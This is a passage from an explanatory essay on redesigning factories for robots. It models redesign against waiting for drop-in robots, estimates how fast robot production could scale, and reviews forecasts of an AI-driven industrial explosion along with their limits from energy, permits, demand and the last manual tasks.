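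Mansfield also tested whether firms were slower to adopt innovations that would make durable equipment obsolete, which is how Paul David later explained the slow spread of electric factories. The effect went in the expected direction but was not statistically significant, and 12 cases are too few to settle the question. Mansfield's figure of 7.8 years also understates how long a full conversion takes, because he counted a firm as an adopter once it had used the innovation anywhere.

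Stokey's account of tractors shows that a better machine may not spread until labour becomes expensive. The quality-adjusted price of tractors fell mostly before 1920, but farmers were slow to buy them. Adoption sped up after the mid-1930s, when wages rose sharply. The payback calculations for the converted shaver line likewise depended heavily on wages.

### Redesign now or wait for better robots?

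A simple model shows what a country gives up by waiting. Suppose that firms start building robot-first plants now and convert 5% of the remaining capacity each year. The converted share after $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-0.05t}.$$

Suppose instead that firms wait $w$ years for robots that fit existing plants, then convert 20% of the remaining capacity each year:

$$1 - e^{-0.20(t-w)}.$$

The drop-in route catches up when the two exponents are equal:

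$$0.05t = 0.20(t - w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{4w}{3}.$$

If the wait is ten years, drop-in robots overtake a little after year 13, when each route has converted about 49% of capacity.

The 5% is close to the replacement rate for equipment. The 20% is a generous guess, since it would convert half of all capacity in 3.5 years. Mansfield's average of 7.8 years corresponds to about 9% a year. The table gives the year when drop-in robots overtake and, in brackets, the share of capacity converted by then.

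| Robot-first rate | Drop-in rate | 5-year wait | 10-year wait | 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Year 7 (28%) | Year 13 (49%) | Year 27 (74%) |
| 3% | 20% | Year 6 (16%) | Year 12 (30%) | Year 24 (51%) |
| 5% | 9% | Year 11 (43%) | Year 23 (68%) | Year 45 (89%) |
| 10% | 20% | Year 10 (63%) | Year 20 (86%) | Year 40 (98%) |

If both kinds of conversion raise a plant's output equally, the drop-in route overtakes the robot-first route in year 13. Waiting for drop-in robots pays off only around year 27, when their cumulative gain in output makes up for the 13 years in which the robot-first route produced more. If a redesigned plant gains twice as much, drop-in robots never overtake, because the robot-first route passes 50% of capacity around year 14 and its annual gain then matches what the drop-in route could deliver by converting every plant.

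The model is biased toward redesign in one respect, because it leaves out the roughly three years the first new plants would take to open. With this delay included, drop-in robots overtake redesign in year 12, when 37% of capacity has been converted.

Firms could also take both routes. If they redesigned 5% of the remaining plants each year, starting now, and from year 10 also put drop-in robots into 20% of the remaining plants each year, they would have converted 74% of capacity by year 13. The two rates are not independent, though, because the prospect of drop-in robots may slow redesign and better AI may speed it up.

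The model omits several other things:

- Robots will probably improve job by job, so there is no single date when the wait ends.
- Some plants make too little of any one product for redesign to pay, so the robot-first share may level off well below 100%.
- New technologies usually spread slowly at first, while both curves here start at full speed.
- Productivity may dip while a plant reorganizes.
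- Makers may not be able to produce enough robots.

Robot supply is a serious limit worldwide. In the earlier shaver examples, 12 arms replaced 18 workers over two shifts, and seven humanoids that worked as fast as people replaced 14. The revised figures for robot density imply about 353 million manufacturing employees worldwide. At these ratios, replacing 5% of them in the first year would take almost 12 million arms, about 20 times the number made in 2025. Replacing 20% would take about 35 million humanoids, more than 2,000 times the number made that year. Some of these employees work in offices, so the true numbers are smaller, but today either rate is realistic only for a single industry or a small country.

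### Making enough robots

Denain and Rivière studied how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They left aside robots that build other robots and assumed ordinary human managers and engineers. Production is now doubling about every three years on average across five types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
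| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

The three-year average growth rate is a poor guide to factories, because most existing robot-first plants rely on arms, which have the slowest growth. Humanoids are growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

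Denain and Rivière estimated the effect of a surge in demand from cases such as fighter planes and tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They conclude that production of established types of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. Applying the same factors to robot arms alone gives about 10 to 20 months. However, wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, while a robot boom might have to rely on profit to get factories to switch.

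Building new robot factories would also take time. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would take 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 production staff, which are not large numbers for the world economy.

The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers of several types. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design uses six, so supply caps production at

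$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000$$

humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Supplies of some motors, screws and sensors would become limits at roughly one to five million.

Makers can expand reducer production without the cleanrooms that chip plants need. Denain and Rivière expect at least four times today's output by 2030, and 10 to 30 times is plausible in a boom. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million humanoids, each doing the work of two people, would replace about 6% of the world's manufacturing workforce in a year. That is close to the 5% assumed for redesign and far below the 20% assumed for drop-in robots.

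Redesigning factories to use robot arms instead of humanoids would let the same supply of reducers equip more robots. A typical six-jointed arm has about one reducer per joint, so the number of reducers in one humanoid could equip roughly three to seven arms, although the types and sizes differ.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar that they call rough, examines what happens once robots can build more robots and factories. In the first stage they describe, which needs no new robots, AI systems would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones and tell them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, the rounded product of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers who move into manual jobs.

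A 200% gain looks too high. A worker with perfect instructions cannot make a press run faster, and the best firms often have better machines, which advice cannot supply. The economic researcher Damon Binder used American data in which the plant at the 90th percentile of an industry produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same labour, capital and materials. He attributes about a third of this gap to management, education and other factors that AI could replace, which implies a gain of about 12%. Readers of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly.

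In Davidson and Hadshar's next stage, AI-directed robots replace human labour entirely and can make more robots. They estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double:

- American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
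- A $100,000 humanoid that works day and night, and twice as productively as an average worker, does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But its makers would need new factories, and building them in a hurry costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace paid engineers and managers.

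They expect many early robots to be humanoids, because most equipment is designed for people. They expect large efficiency gains later, from equipment that doesn't have to suit people. Redesign therefore matters mostly after the boom has started.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and Binder argues that it could also control robots. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and adds data on their buildings and equipment. He then uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

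Binder finds that output could double about once a year. He argues that today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds costs to the calculation one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| Cost added | Plants used as much as now | Plants running around the clock |
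|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Harder mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The "every year" headline leaves out consumption, which doubles most of the estimates. Binder argues that rival firms and countries would reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. This is a guess about politics, though it may be true in an arms race.

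The early years would also be slower. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal for such growth. Energy production, the slowest important sector, would take four to five years to double under Binder's most plausible assumptions, and about two more years to double again. Reusing old buildings and machines would save at most a few months, because most are in use and much of the surplus is housing. In this model, new plants soon outnumber the old ones, so how fast owners convert existing factories hardly matters.

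### What redesign adds to the forecasts

Binder's headline figure assumes that robots use the production methods of 2017, so it does not depend on redesign. He calls this conservative because those methods suit human workers at human wages. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect of changing them. Removing offices, driver's cabs, staff rooms and services that exist only for people brings the doubling time to about nine months. Better management, cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and more use of cheap robot labour bring it to about six and a half. His overall range is four to eight months. Binder is most confident about the savings from removing people. His figures for the cheaper machines rely partly on an AI model's engineering estimates.

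Construction time limits how much redesign can speed growth. Suppose that each dollar of factories and machines makes $a$ dollars' worth of new ones per year, and that each new one takes $\tau$ years to start producing. The economy then grows at a rate $g$ that satisfies

$$g = a e^{-g\tau}.$$

With no delay, $g$ equals $a$. In the next table, redesign doubles $a$ from 0.8 to 1.6. Binder points out that firms spend the money gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, or about 14 months for a 28-month American project.

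| Delay | Doubling time before redesign | Doubling time after redesign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 14 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Redesigning factories halves the doubling time if construction is instant, but cuts it by only a third if factories are built at the speed of large American projects. Faster construction and better factory design therefore reinforce each other.

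Some of Binder's redesigned factories would look old-fashioned. When robot labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five, because it uses less machinery per ton of steel. This is nearly the opposite of the approach at Drachten, because fixtures, feeders and purpose-built machines are most valuable when dexterity is scarce. If capable robots became very cheap, firms would keep the parts of redesign that save capital and might drop others.

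None of the three forecasts estimates what redesigning factories could achieve with today's robots. Denain and Rivière ask how many robots firms could make after a breakthrough in ability, and the other two forecasts start when AI can do people's work. Any gains from robot-first plants before then would be in addition to the gains they forecast. Binder acknowledges that an economy that had already shifted towards automation would make the transition faster.

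### Energy, permits, demand and the last manual tasks

Critics of these forecasts doubt that physical change can happen as fast as predicted. Denain and Ho (2026, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*) argue that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will be but much less about how hard particular technologies are to build, with the exception of Binder's work on energy.

Energy is the best-supported limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and estimates that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the four hours of battery storage in one of his solar calculations was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Another reader thought advanced chips might be the bottleneck.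 Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that a chip bottleneck might not show up in his data because chips are grouped into a larger sector.

Permits could slow construction everywhere. Binder's fastest estimates assume no regulatory delays. He argues that a state or country that bans the robots will lose the business to one that allows them. This is a good argument that some place would allow rapid growth, but a weaker one that most would. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation and production bottlenecks among nine arguments against expecting growth about ten times as fast as today's.

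Kroger's warehouses show what happens to a single automated business when orders do not arrive. For the economy as a whole, Binder says that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is certainly a need for more. But readers asked how people would pay for it if robots took their jobs. That depends on who owns the robots and how governments share the income, which cannot be predicted from input-output tables.

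The objection closest to factory design is that some tasks will stay manual. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still have to do a fraction $s$ of the work, production can grow by at most

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

before it needs more workers. For one task in 20 this is a factor of 20, and he expects engineers to automate the last tasks before then. If people still had to do 30% of the work, as in Fang and colleagues' example, the limit would be only 3.3. The freed workers would also need the right skills and have to live near the work.

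Redesign can raise this limit without any improvement in robots by eliminating tasks, as Boothroyd did with fasteners and Tesla with its fibreglass mats.
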